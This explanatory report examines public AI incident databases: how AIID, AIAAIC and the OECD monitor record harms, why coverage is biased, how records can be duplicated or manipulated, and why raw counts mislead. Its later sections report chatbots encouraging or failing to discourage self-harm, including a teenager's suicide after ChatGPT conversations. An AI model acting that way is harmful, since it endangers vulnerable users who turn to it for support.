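# Coverage bias and manipulation risk in openly edited AI incident databases

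## What AI incident databases are and who can change them

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. Researchers, companies and governments consult them to learn how AI systems fail in use. The idea comes from aviation. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits the study of archived accidents with much of the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

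Unlike aviation, AI mostly has no investigators who go to the scene of an accident. The people who maintain AI incident databases work from newspapers, court documents and links sent in by the public. Many harms may therefore never reach them, and companies might try to influence what does to protect their reputations. How serious these problems are depends on how each database works, and the databases differ more than their names suggest.

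### Four public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", its executive director, Sean McGregor, told a US government workshop (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The non-profit Partnership on AI introduced it to the public in *When AI Systems Fail*, and a dedicated organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to the title of McGregor's talk. Editors also give each event an incident number, and the newest one on the *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697 on 21 September 2026. The true number of incidents is probably a little lower, since editors retire duplicates. The database grows by about fifty incidents a month, based on the 148 new numbers that Atherton (2026) reported for May to July in *AI Incident Roundup*.

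Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a source, usually a news story and sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice, but a few people contribute most of the incidents. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page lists Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, anonymous contributors with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, described the database as crowd-sourced, but on the leaderboard's figures, roughly half of its incidents came in through Atherton.

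Charlie Pownall founded the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in June 2019. It covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI, and includes controversies as well as incidents. Pownall started it as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open public-interest resource, independent of government and industry, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Its material comes mostly from the news and from volunteers. No recent count of entries is available. Jeremy Singer-Vine put the spreadsheet at more than 1,000 entries in an undated note reprinted in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, but the current total is probably much higher.

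The largest collection belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its monitor (AIM) entered a first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. At the start of December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The entries come from a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort them, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AIM has more than ten times as many entries as the AIID, but this ratio does not measure harm. AIM uses software that reads articles faster than two editors can, and it also includes hazards, which are events that have not happened yet.

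The MIT AI Risk Repository often appears alongside these three, but it lists risks rather than events. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extract its categories from published classifications of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories from 43 documents. The current total is over 1,700 from 74, according to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The repository can include "AI-enabled fraud" whether or not anyone has lost money to it. Incidents still influence it indirectly, because some of the documents draw on incident data. One document, added in December 2025, analyses 499 publicly reported incidents.

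The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs an incident tracker, which draws its reports from the AIID and so is not a fifth collection. The Initiative uses a language model to label each report by type and severity of harm, and it warns users of sampling bias in the underlying reports. Because the tracker and the AIID share the same reports, a trend that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

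### Incidents, hazards, reports and records

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm. McGregor and colleagues chose the word "incident" because "accidents" and "failures" exclude deliberate harm, such as harm done with a faked video, and "vulnerabilities" and "threats" do not describe events.

Each database defines an incident differently, so a case can qualify for one and not another. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts both alleged harm and near harm as incidents. Near harm means that only something outside the system prevented the damage. It is an incident if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

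The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If a system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls this an AI hazard. A voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk stops at the last moment is therefore an incident under the AIID's rule but a hazard under the OECD's wording. Hazards can also be much more remote. One AIM entry of 1 December 2026 concerns a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out asset values worldwide. The AIID's closest term to "hazard" is "issue", and its editors keep issues separate from incidents.

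A report is a single source, such as a news article. An incident record is the database entry that groups all the reports on one event. In May 2026 the AIID had roughly four reports for every incident record, so counting reports partly measures how much journalists covered each event.

One record does not always represent one harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that some AIID entries cover hundreds of cases and others only one. A few are composite records, which describe a general pattern or statistic rather than a particular event.

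### Open submission is not open editing

People often describe these databases as open, which can mean two things. Under open submission, anyone may propose an entry, but someone else decides whether to publish it. Under open editing, anyone may change the published text directly, as on a wiki. Most AI incident databases, including these four, are not wikis.

| Collection | Who can propose an entry | Who decides what readers see |
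|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, for comparison | Almost anyone | Almost anyone, by editing the page |
| AIID | Anyone | Two incident editors |
| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone | Its own editors |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Anyone, but only a published document | The research team |
| AIM | Nobody outside the OECD, as of September 2025 | Language models that sort news stories |

The projects also differ in when they check changes. Wikipedia mainly reviews edits after publication, so a bad edit can stay live until someone notices and corrects it. The AIID reviews submissions before publishing them, under written rules that its editors keep extending. AIAAIC publishes a spreadsheet and asks readers who want to filter it to make their own copy, which keeps them from changing the original. At MIT, at least one reviewer screens each suggested document, and the team publishes a list of what it accepted and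 rejected, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The OECD was still developing an open submission process for AIM in September 2025.

A company that dislikes an AIID record cannot rewrite it directly. It would have to persuade an editor or supply the sources the editor works from. To change an AIM record, it would have to influence the press, or at least the articles that the software processes. Evidence about manipulation on Wikipedia therefore applies only partly to these databases. The evidence shows what interested parties attempt when they can edit directly, but much less about how often they get past a gatekeeper.

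The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on two incident editors, which leaves few people for an outsider to influence and limits how many submissions the database can process. It accepts anonymous submissions, so readers cannot always tell whether a contributor had a stake in the story. Its list of major contributors includes people with past or present ties to Microsoft and Google. This is no sign of bad faith, since engineers know where systems break, but it does show that industry insiders take part. The AIID has also announced a one-year trial partnership that promises independent AI safety and compliance firms "direct input into the development of the database". The offer does not amount to control over records, but it gives firms that sell services to companies using AI a commercial route to influence that ordinary readers lack.

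### Coverage bias and strategic editing

Coverage bias is a systematic difference between the harms that occur and the harms that a database records. It can arise without bad intent. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events because editors find such stories more easily.

Strategic editing means deliberately adding, removing or rewording entries to benefit someone with a stake in them. A developer might press for a softer title, or a competitor might submit every unflattering story about a rival. Campaigners can do this too.

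People often misclassify a common case that falls between coverage bias and manipulation, in which a company learns that its product harmed someone and keeps quiet. The company acts out of self-interest, but nobody has altered the database, so the result is a gap in coverage. Rules against dishonest editing would not help here, but a legal duty to report might. Coverage gaps and manipulation can look identical from the outside because a missing record gives no indication of why it is missing.

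### The reporting funnel

A harm must pass through six steps, together called the reporting funnel, before it becomes an incident record. It can drop out at any step.

1. Detection. Someone notices that something went wrong. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects may see only a polite refusal.
2. Attribution to AI. Someone connects the harm to an AI system and not to bad luck or a careless clerk.
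3. Recording. Someone writes it down, in a complaint, a log or a police report.
4. Disclosure. The account leaves private hands and becomes public.
5. Capture. The database's editors or software find the public account.
6. Fit with scope. The event meets that database's definition.

Incident 1695 in the AIID went through all six steps. An Australian patient agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her appointment with a urologist, and the tool reportedly added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Somebody had to notice the error, trace it to the tool rather than the doctor, and keep the evidence. The patient then spoke to the broadcaster ABC, which ran the story in August 2026, and the AIID had a record of it by late September. If nobody had reread the notes, the error would have stayed in her file and no database would have recorded it.

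Atherton gave Booth a similar account of the later steps, saying that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and people submit only some of that coverage. The earlier steps are harder to observe. The AI actor, meaning the organisation that provides or deploys the system, often holds the logs and complaints, so it has considerable influence over what is recorded and disclosed long before an editor is involved.

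The steps multiply because each works only on what the one before let through. If p₁ is the chance that an event passes the first step, p₂ the chance that it then passes the second, and so on, the chance that it ends up as a record is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

As an invented example, suppose a conspicuous harm, such as a robotaxi crash, passes each of the six steps with probability 0.9, while a quiet harm, such as a wrongful rejection by hiring software, passes each with probability 0.5. The crash's chance of ending up in the database is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the rejection's is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If each happened 10,000 times, the database would hold about 5,314 crashes and 156 rejections, a ratio of about 34 to 1. The crash is only 1.8 times as likely to pass any one step, but over six steps that difference compounds to 1.8⁶, or about 34.

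The example assumes that the steps are independent, so passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. Real steps are probably correlated, since a death that makes the news is also easier to document and to fit under a definition. If every event that passed one step passed them all, the recorded shares would be 90% and 50%, and the ratio would fall to 1.8 to 1. The figure of 34 illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any real pair of harms.

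Even someone who knew all six probabilities could not determine from the counts how dangerous the systems are. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines the tendency to report with exposure, which is the amount of use that could lead to a harm, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. A rising count may mean more reporting, more use or more dangerous systems.

By the same arithmetic, the databases can fix only part of the problem by themselves. If better software for finding news stories, for example, raised one step for the quiet harm from 0.5 to 0.9, the harm's recorded share would rise from 1.6% to 2.8%, and crashes would still outnumber it 19 to 1. Better capture doesn't help when an applicant never learned that a program had turned her down.

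## The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC: records chosen by editors

A handful of editors decide what enters the AIID, and they follow published rules. The current guide, by Atherton and McGregor and dated 1 October 2026, covers topics from the choice of sources to the use of "allegedly". An outsider can use it to follow a submission most of the way to publication.

### From submission to record

Throughout the guide, Atherton and McGregor use the example of an emergency motion with AI-generated legal errors that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a US bankruptcy case. To submit an article about the motion to the database, a reader fills in a form with the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and marks it as an incident or an issue. If the database already covers the event, the reader can give the number of the existing record.

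An editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The bankruptcy motion qualifies because the errors reached a court. If a colleague had caught them in a private draft, the editor would normally have classed them as a product error or an issue. Editors also reject stories that involve AI only incidentally, such as when ordinary security failings leak employee data from a company's AI programme. A chatbot outage doesn't count unless it had serious consequences, however many users complain.

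One source can be enough if it supports the essential facts. Editors prefer public primary documents, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, followed by independent news reports, then specialist or local sources with unique facts, and finally first-hand social media posts. When reports are equally good, editors choose the earliest one that is free to read.

The choice of first source for an incident can affect later research. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, used only the first report linked to each AIID incident.

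The preference for primary documents also lets companies influence a record, because a company that publishes a detailed account early may supply the facts the record relies on. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did while still protecting itself on who was responsible. They advise editors to consider who produced each source, and they think a mix of official documents and journalism is the strongest basis for a record.

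Before opening a new record, the editor checks whether the event already has one. If it does, the editor adds any later article, lawsuit or official investigation to that record as another report. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database still lists one incident. Without this rule, companies that attract lawsuits would accumulate incidents without causing further harm.

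The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. If the claim comes from a pending lawsuit or a single source's allegation, the title must include a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". Editors can drop the qualifier if the company has admitted the event, or if a court or regulator has formally found a violation. If the company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the wrongdoing remains "alleged". The guide's model title for the bankruptcy motion has no qualifier.

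Editors name the developer of an AI system only if a source identifies it. Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing from a law firm's clients that the firm used a tool from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The rule protects developers from false accusations, but it also keeps an incident off a developer's record if the developer's role never becomes public.

### Corrections and replies

Later reporting sometimes undermines a record, for example if material reported as a deepfake turns out to be genuine. Editors should then add the uncertainty to the record, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection. They should also correct errors openly and leave a note if they change which events a record covers. Most other notes are optional, so readers cannot always tell why a record looks as it does.

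Routine maintenance can change the statistics too. If the database has listed one company under two names, merging the names raises the company's incident count even though no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

A company named in a record can send the database a response or contact the staff to discuss one, according to the AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*. A good response explains what happened, why, and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat. One example on the page is from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company wrote that its robots had driven over 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The AIID published an excerpt and noted that it contained few details about prevention.

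This right only allows adding a statement. Neither the guide nor the response page includes a formal procedure for appealing the editors' decisions.

Few companies have used even this limited right. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 163 reports, spread over 48 incidents, that AIID editors had tagged as responses. Only five were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer, and none appeared to have come to the database directly from a company. The others were mostly reactions from victims, legislators and other parties, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained. The 2026 guide defines "response" more broadly, including court orders, official investigations and action by the people harmed, so a rise in responses would not show that companies had become more forthcoming.

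### The AIAAIC Repository

AIAAIC's process is similar but less documented. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires the submitter's real name and email address, a description of the event and its effects, the organisations involved, and links to trusted coverage. Editors keep each submission confidential and review it against criteria in a user guide.

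AIAAIC requires a real name, so its editors know who sent a story, unlike AIID editors who receive an anonymous tip. Readers of the repository do not know who sent it. The requirement probably deters some companies from secretly reporting a rival's failures. But the form has no field for an employer or a conflict of interest, so the editors may learn little from an unfamiliar name.

AIAAIC also uses the form to invite cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy or backlash. This is a legitimate interest for a transparency project, but if secretive organisations feature heavily in the repository, one reason may be that AIAAIC asked for such cases.

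A company that objects to an entry can use the contact link for complaints on the repository's front sheet, as can anyone else.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares incident collections, notes that people select and sort the entries by hand. The repository had at least 1,478 entries by March 2026, the number in the sample for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid, Giudici and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for classifying harms that an AIAAIC working group, including Pownall, developed. In the first nine rounds of testing, the group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. A project that relies on volunteers could hardly give every entry that much attention.

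### Events that do not fit in one record

Even careful editors have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the AIID and identified cases where its rules were hard to apply. The paper is an account by insiders, not an independent audit. Atherton and McGregor edit the database, Heather Frase sits on its board, Kevin Paeth works for an institute that supports it, and Nikiforos Pittaras created one of its classification schemes. The paper gives no figures for how often each difficulty arises.

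The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, is their main example. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Families faced severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

The start of this incident is hard to date because it is unclear when the faulty algorithmic components entered the decision process. The end is also hard to date, since a child's separation from their parents does not stop when officials switch off the software. Under the current guide, editors date an ongoing episode from the first documented harm, such as the earliest known discriminatory decision. If they cannot establish that, they use the date of a lawsuit, an investigation or the first public report. The date on a record may therefore reflect when someone first kept evidence. A chart of incidents per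 year would also put the whole scandal in a single year.

Editors must also choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family. The AIID uses one record for the whole scandal. If its editors had opened records for just 1,000 of the families, the scandal would make up more than a third of the incidents in the database today. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst who counts records would reach very different conclusions about the dangers of government algorithms depending on which one the editors made.

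Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. The AIID has one record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for broad Russian influence operations that lasted many months. Under the 2026 guide, editors may keep one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it, and may attach the same article to both. This helps readers find the event, but anyone who adds up the records may count some harms twice.

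Widely used products can also fail many people in nearly the same way. Some AIID records concern one Tesla crash, while Incident 711 covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Chatbots make the problem worse because even a low error rate can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a category for such repeats. A "variant" involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. News reports often lack the technical detail to show whether two crashes had the same cause, which can make the category hard to apply. The current guide recommends a looser "related incident" link in doubtful cases.

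Some harms are visible only across a whole population. Incident 348 concerns research suggesting that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. The recommendations may have damaged public debate even if no single viewer suffered an identifiable injury. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, editors should classify a study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. Incident 348 might not qualify as an incident if submitted today, so a future fall in recorded societal harms could result from this rule alone.

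Other uncertainties would remain under any rule. Outsiders rarely know how a system was configured or how many people it affected. The company may not know either, if its logs were poor or have been destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, though it would presumably narrow the gaps that exist only because companies keep information private.

### A few people supply most of the reports

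The number of reports on an AIID incident can depend on how long a submitter spent searching for articles, so it is an unreliable measure of public attention. Richards and colleagues, three Cambridge researchers, considered using it as one and decided against it. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and found between one and 58 reports per incident. Often a single prolific submitter had supplied many of an incident's reports. One such submitter described stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

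Most submitters have contributed only one report, while a handful have contributed hundreds. The top submitters are current or former editors. Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters in 2024.

The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 reports, about 54% of the 6,173 in the database in May 2026. Anonymous contributors account for 934 (15%) and Khoa Lam for 417 (7%). The leaderboard and the total may come from slightly different dates, but correcting for this would barely change the shares.

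Atherton is both the main contributor and the lead editor, which weakens review before publication. For roughly half the incidents, the person who found the story is also one of the two people who decide whether to include it. The guide does not require a second editor to approve a record, so much of the database may reflect one careful person's judgement without a separate check. This arrangement is common in small volunteer projects and does not suggest that Atherton's decisions are poor.

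### Funding and governance

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID, has three voting board members. Patrick Hall teaches at George Washington University, is affiliated with AI risk consultancies, and is a leading contributor of reports. Frase heads Veraitech and specialises in testing AI. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, co-founded an AI company that Salesforce later bought. He also leads a research centre that receives funding from Underwriters Laboratories, which is known for product-safety testing. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the related UL Research Institutes, gives the AIID substantial support, and its staff include engineers who work on the database. The Collaborative publishes its tax return, so outsiders can examine its finances.

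None of the three biographies lists a current job at a major AI developer. They show closer ties to the business of testing AI and advising on its risks. Developers would usually prefer fewer recorded incidents, but firms that sell risk advice may benefit if incidents seem frequent and serious. There is no evidence that this incentive has influenced any record, but a search for conflicts of interest only among AI developers would miss it. The incentive matters more because the AIID has a trial partnership with safety and compliance firms.

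AI companies had a more direct connection to the project's early sponsor, the Partnership on AI. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, the Partnership has corporate funders, and its bylaws require equal numbers of board members from companies and non-profits. The page also describes the organisation as independent and says no single partner can dictate its decisions. Such sponsorship could influence a database's priorities or budget, but it is a poor way to change a particular record.

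Less information is available about AIAAIC's finances. Neither its front sheet nor its entry in the OECD's catalogue lists any funders. The entry describes the repository as independent, but the OECD does not vet catalogue entries, so this is best read as AIAAIC's own description. According to a 2024 copy of the front sheet, only "Premium members" could see data on the impact of incidents, so outside researchers may have been unable to check AIAAIC's judgements about how much harm an incident caused.

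### What review before publication prevents and costs

Review before publication protects well against crude manipulation. For example, a company's rival cannot flood the database with duplicates unless the editors fail to notice. The editors also filter out general complaints, speculative risks and stories that have little to do with AI. It is unclear how many dishonest submissions they have stopped, since the leaderboard only credits contributions.

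Editorial review offers weaker protection against misleading sources. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim. An editor can check that an article supports a record, but can seldom check that the article is true. Someone trying to get a false claim into the AIID would therefore have a better chance if they first misled a journalist into reporting it.

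Delay is the most visible drawback of having editors choose the records. Two years after the AIID's public launch, McGregor and colleagues reported a backlog of submissions that described risks but no harm, which is partly why they created the "issue" category. The AIID's *About* page lists researchers at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, who have collected "a large number of incidents" that still await entry. The undated page does not show how long those incidents have been waiting.

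Delays can create false trends. In a student project, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found a drop in AIID reports for 2022 and attributed it to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. Reports then rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Part of that rise was surely real, but the low 2022 count makes it look steeper than it was.

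The editors' workload has grown since. The AIID had slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022 and 962 in March 2025, an increase of about 20 a month. It now adds about 50 a month with two incident editors. It also seems to collect fewer reports on each incident. eDiscovery Today (2026), a trade blog, put the total at 1,500 or more incidents in June 2026. If that is right, the database gained roughly 540 incidents and 1,430 reports in a little over a year, or 2.7 reports per new incident, compared with 4.9 for the earlier ones. The editors may have less time to look for more sources, or journalists may write less about each new failure. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

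Classification has lagged further behind. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 214 of the 750 or so incidents had labels from the AIID's main scheme for describing harm, and 188 had labels from its scheme for technical causes. A researcher who relied on either set of labels would have studied about a quarter of the database.

The editors' interests and habits also affect which incidents get recorded. For some of the earliest records, contributors searched Google and opened relevant links from the first three pages of results, according to the AI Incident Database's account of its history. This would have favoured stories that were already prominent. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They warned that the focus on police technology might result from sampling, because a small team of editors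 had submitted many of the reports.

In their guide, Atherton and McGregor warn editors against accepting weak allegations that fit their existing beliefs about a company or country. They suggest remedies for this and other biases, including looking for contrary reporting and searching local sources. These are good habits, but they depend on editors noticing their own mistakes.

Clearer rules can only partly solve this. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated revisions of the AIID's harm scheme reduced but did not eliminate disagreement among annotators, partly because they have different cultural and personal experiences. Deciding whether an event is an incident requires similar judgement. Researchers could inexpensively test how consistent these decisions are by giving a random sample of accepted and rejected submissions to a second reader who did not know the first decision. Frequent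 disagreement would show that some of the patterns in the database come from its editors.

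## The OECD monitor and the count of chatbot self-harm cases

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to do the job that two editors do at the AIID, so it has no backlog of submissions and can follow the news of many countries every day. But the software often opens several records for one event, or one record for a general trend. Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this distorts the count for one kind of harm, chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm.

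### From news story to record

AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a commercial news service that groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event with concepts. AIM retrieves only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". If reporters describe a faulty benefits algorithm as a "computer error", AIM may miss the story.

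Language models then sort the events, according to the OECD's account of its method. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. The larger GPT-4o reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. If GPT-4o labels an event an incident but labels two of its three articles hazards, the event is classified as a hazard.

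A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the record's title and summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, and AIM favours outlets that rank highly in their own country. The model writes the summary when AIM adds the record, so a correction published a month later would not normally change it.

Finally, AIM checks whether it already has a record of the event. It converts the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar lists. AIM then uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it creates a new record.

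The OECD gives two figures for AIM's output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure is closer to the truth, since AIM had 14,530 records when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 and about 19,660 in early December, an increase of roughly 25 a day.

The OECD's description of the method gives no error rate for any of these steps, but some mistakes are easy to find. On 5 December 2026, AIM added a romance scam in Taiwan in which bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money. This looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, because the loss never happened. The software described the harm as "narrowly averted" but labelled the case an incident.

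AIM also uses OpenAI's models to assess news about OpenAI. There is no sign that they favor the company, and AIM has many records critical of ChatGPT. The OECD could check for bias cheaply by running a sample of stories through another developer's model.

### Duplicates and composite records

Most duplicates probably arise because AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Four days is long enough to cover a minor car crash but far too short for a death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a bill over the following year.

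Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *Adam Raine* page lists one incident with nine reports. The OECD monitor, AIM, has several records of the case. It added *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) in August, when the family sued, and *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) in November, apparently because OpenAI had denied responsibility for the death. It added *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) in April 2026, when Raine's mother was campaigning for new legislation.

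His death also seems to appear in records that cover more than one person. The OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) covers a hearing where the parents of two teenagers spoke. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) combines the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. His death may therefore have led to five records.

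The final check for similar summaries should catch repeats like these, but it can miss even those opened on the same day. On 4 December 2026, AIM opened two records for the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000, both attributing the fall to fears that AI would break cryptography.

Composite records have a different cause. A news story about a widespread problem passes the classifier because it describes real harm, even though it concerns no particular event. AIM's incidents for 4 December include AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. This counts as one incident, as does a single South Korean pupil's cheating in exams, listed the next day.

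The OECD monitor can also record research as an incident. The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) records a study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. These users were harmed separately, before the study appeared, and some of their cases may already have been in the news.

### What shares of coverage can show

The OECD's own analysis of AIM, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time instead of raw totals. Some shares grow, some shrink, and others surge intermittently. The paper treats these movements as changes in attention and visibility, a narrower claim than that the harms themselves have become more or less common.

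Shares have the advantage that they can stay the same when newspapers publish more about AI, while the count for every theme rises. However, a share also depends on everything else in the news. If cyberattacks account for 100 of 1,000 records one year and 150 of 2,000 the next, their share falls from 10% to 7.5%, although the number of recorded attacks has risen by half.

The same caution applies to the claim on AIM's front page that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. More coverage of product launches would lower that share even if products were no safer.

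Duplicates can also distort each theme's share, because a theme with long court cases, such as child safety, will tend to generate more records per victim than a theme whose stories end within four days.

### Seventy-seven records and three cases

To estimate harm from incident records, an analyst must first decide what to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose putting every question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They call this format SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe.

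In the main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The opportunity for harm arises when the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The question therefore counts conversations, not people or deaths, and a conversation with a bad answer counts even if the user came to no harm.

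They then searched both databases for 2024 and 2025, with a language model doing the first sift.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching records in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |

AIM's raw count of cases rose almost tenfold from 2024 to 2025. Without duplicates and composites, the 77 records for 2025 come down to three individual cases, compared with one in 2024. The count still tripled, but a second case in 2024 would have halved that ratio.

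Removing composite records can also make the count too low. In November 2025 AIM added the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), which covers seven lawsuits over several deaths and breakdowns. An analyst who deletes this record because it covers more than one event also removes several people from the count, unless they have their own records. The figure of three therefore undercounts the Americans whose cases reached the news that year.

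The AIID, with about a tenth as many entries as AIM, had six individual cases for 2025. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different filters, but AIM's much greater size did not give it better coverage of these cases.

Sean McGregor, one of the study's seven authors, is the AIID's executive director, so the study's comparison of the two databases is not independent. Its criticism of AIM is still well founded, because the OECD itself describes the four-day problem and anyone can find duplicates on AIM's public list.

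### How 12 records became 10,014 harms

The AIID also has composite records, which distorted the count of harms more than the count of records. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were composites, and three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers.

Because one record can cover many harms, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the lowest and highest number of harms in each record, then added up the estimates. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite records accounted for nearly all of the increase.

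The first is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title refers to at least 10,000 chatbots that promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors. It is probably the source of the 10,000 in the lower figure. The record cites only CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), which reports that the research firm Graphika found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualised personas of minors. The article gives no number for chatbots that promote self-harm. The database's summary applied the figure to all three harms, and by default the language model was given little more than the record's title and summary. The total for self-harm conversations therefore seems to include 10,000 chatbots from a different category of harm.

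The other is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which draws on OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. The record gives a figure of hundreds of thousands a week. That figure includes users who showed signs of distress, whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly. In the study's terms, users with suicidal thoughts count as exposure rather than harm.

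This problem also affects deepfake investment scams, for which the same method produced an estimate of between 23 and 970,166 harms from 21 AIID records for 2025.

The study's procedure allows a trend to be reported from a database only if at least three records match in each period. The AIID had two for 2024, so this rule should have excluded its trend. Mengesha and colleagues still describe the database figures as consistent in direction with their main estimate, but this is weak support given how the 10,000 came about.

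The main estimate hardly depends on these figures, because the database total serves only as a lower bound on the true number of harms. The estimate for 2025 is 4 million harmful conversations, about 400 times that bound.

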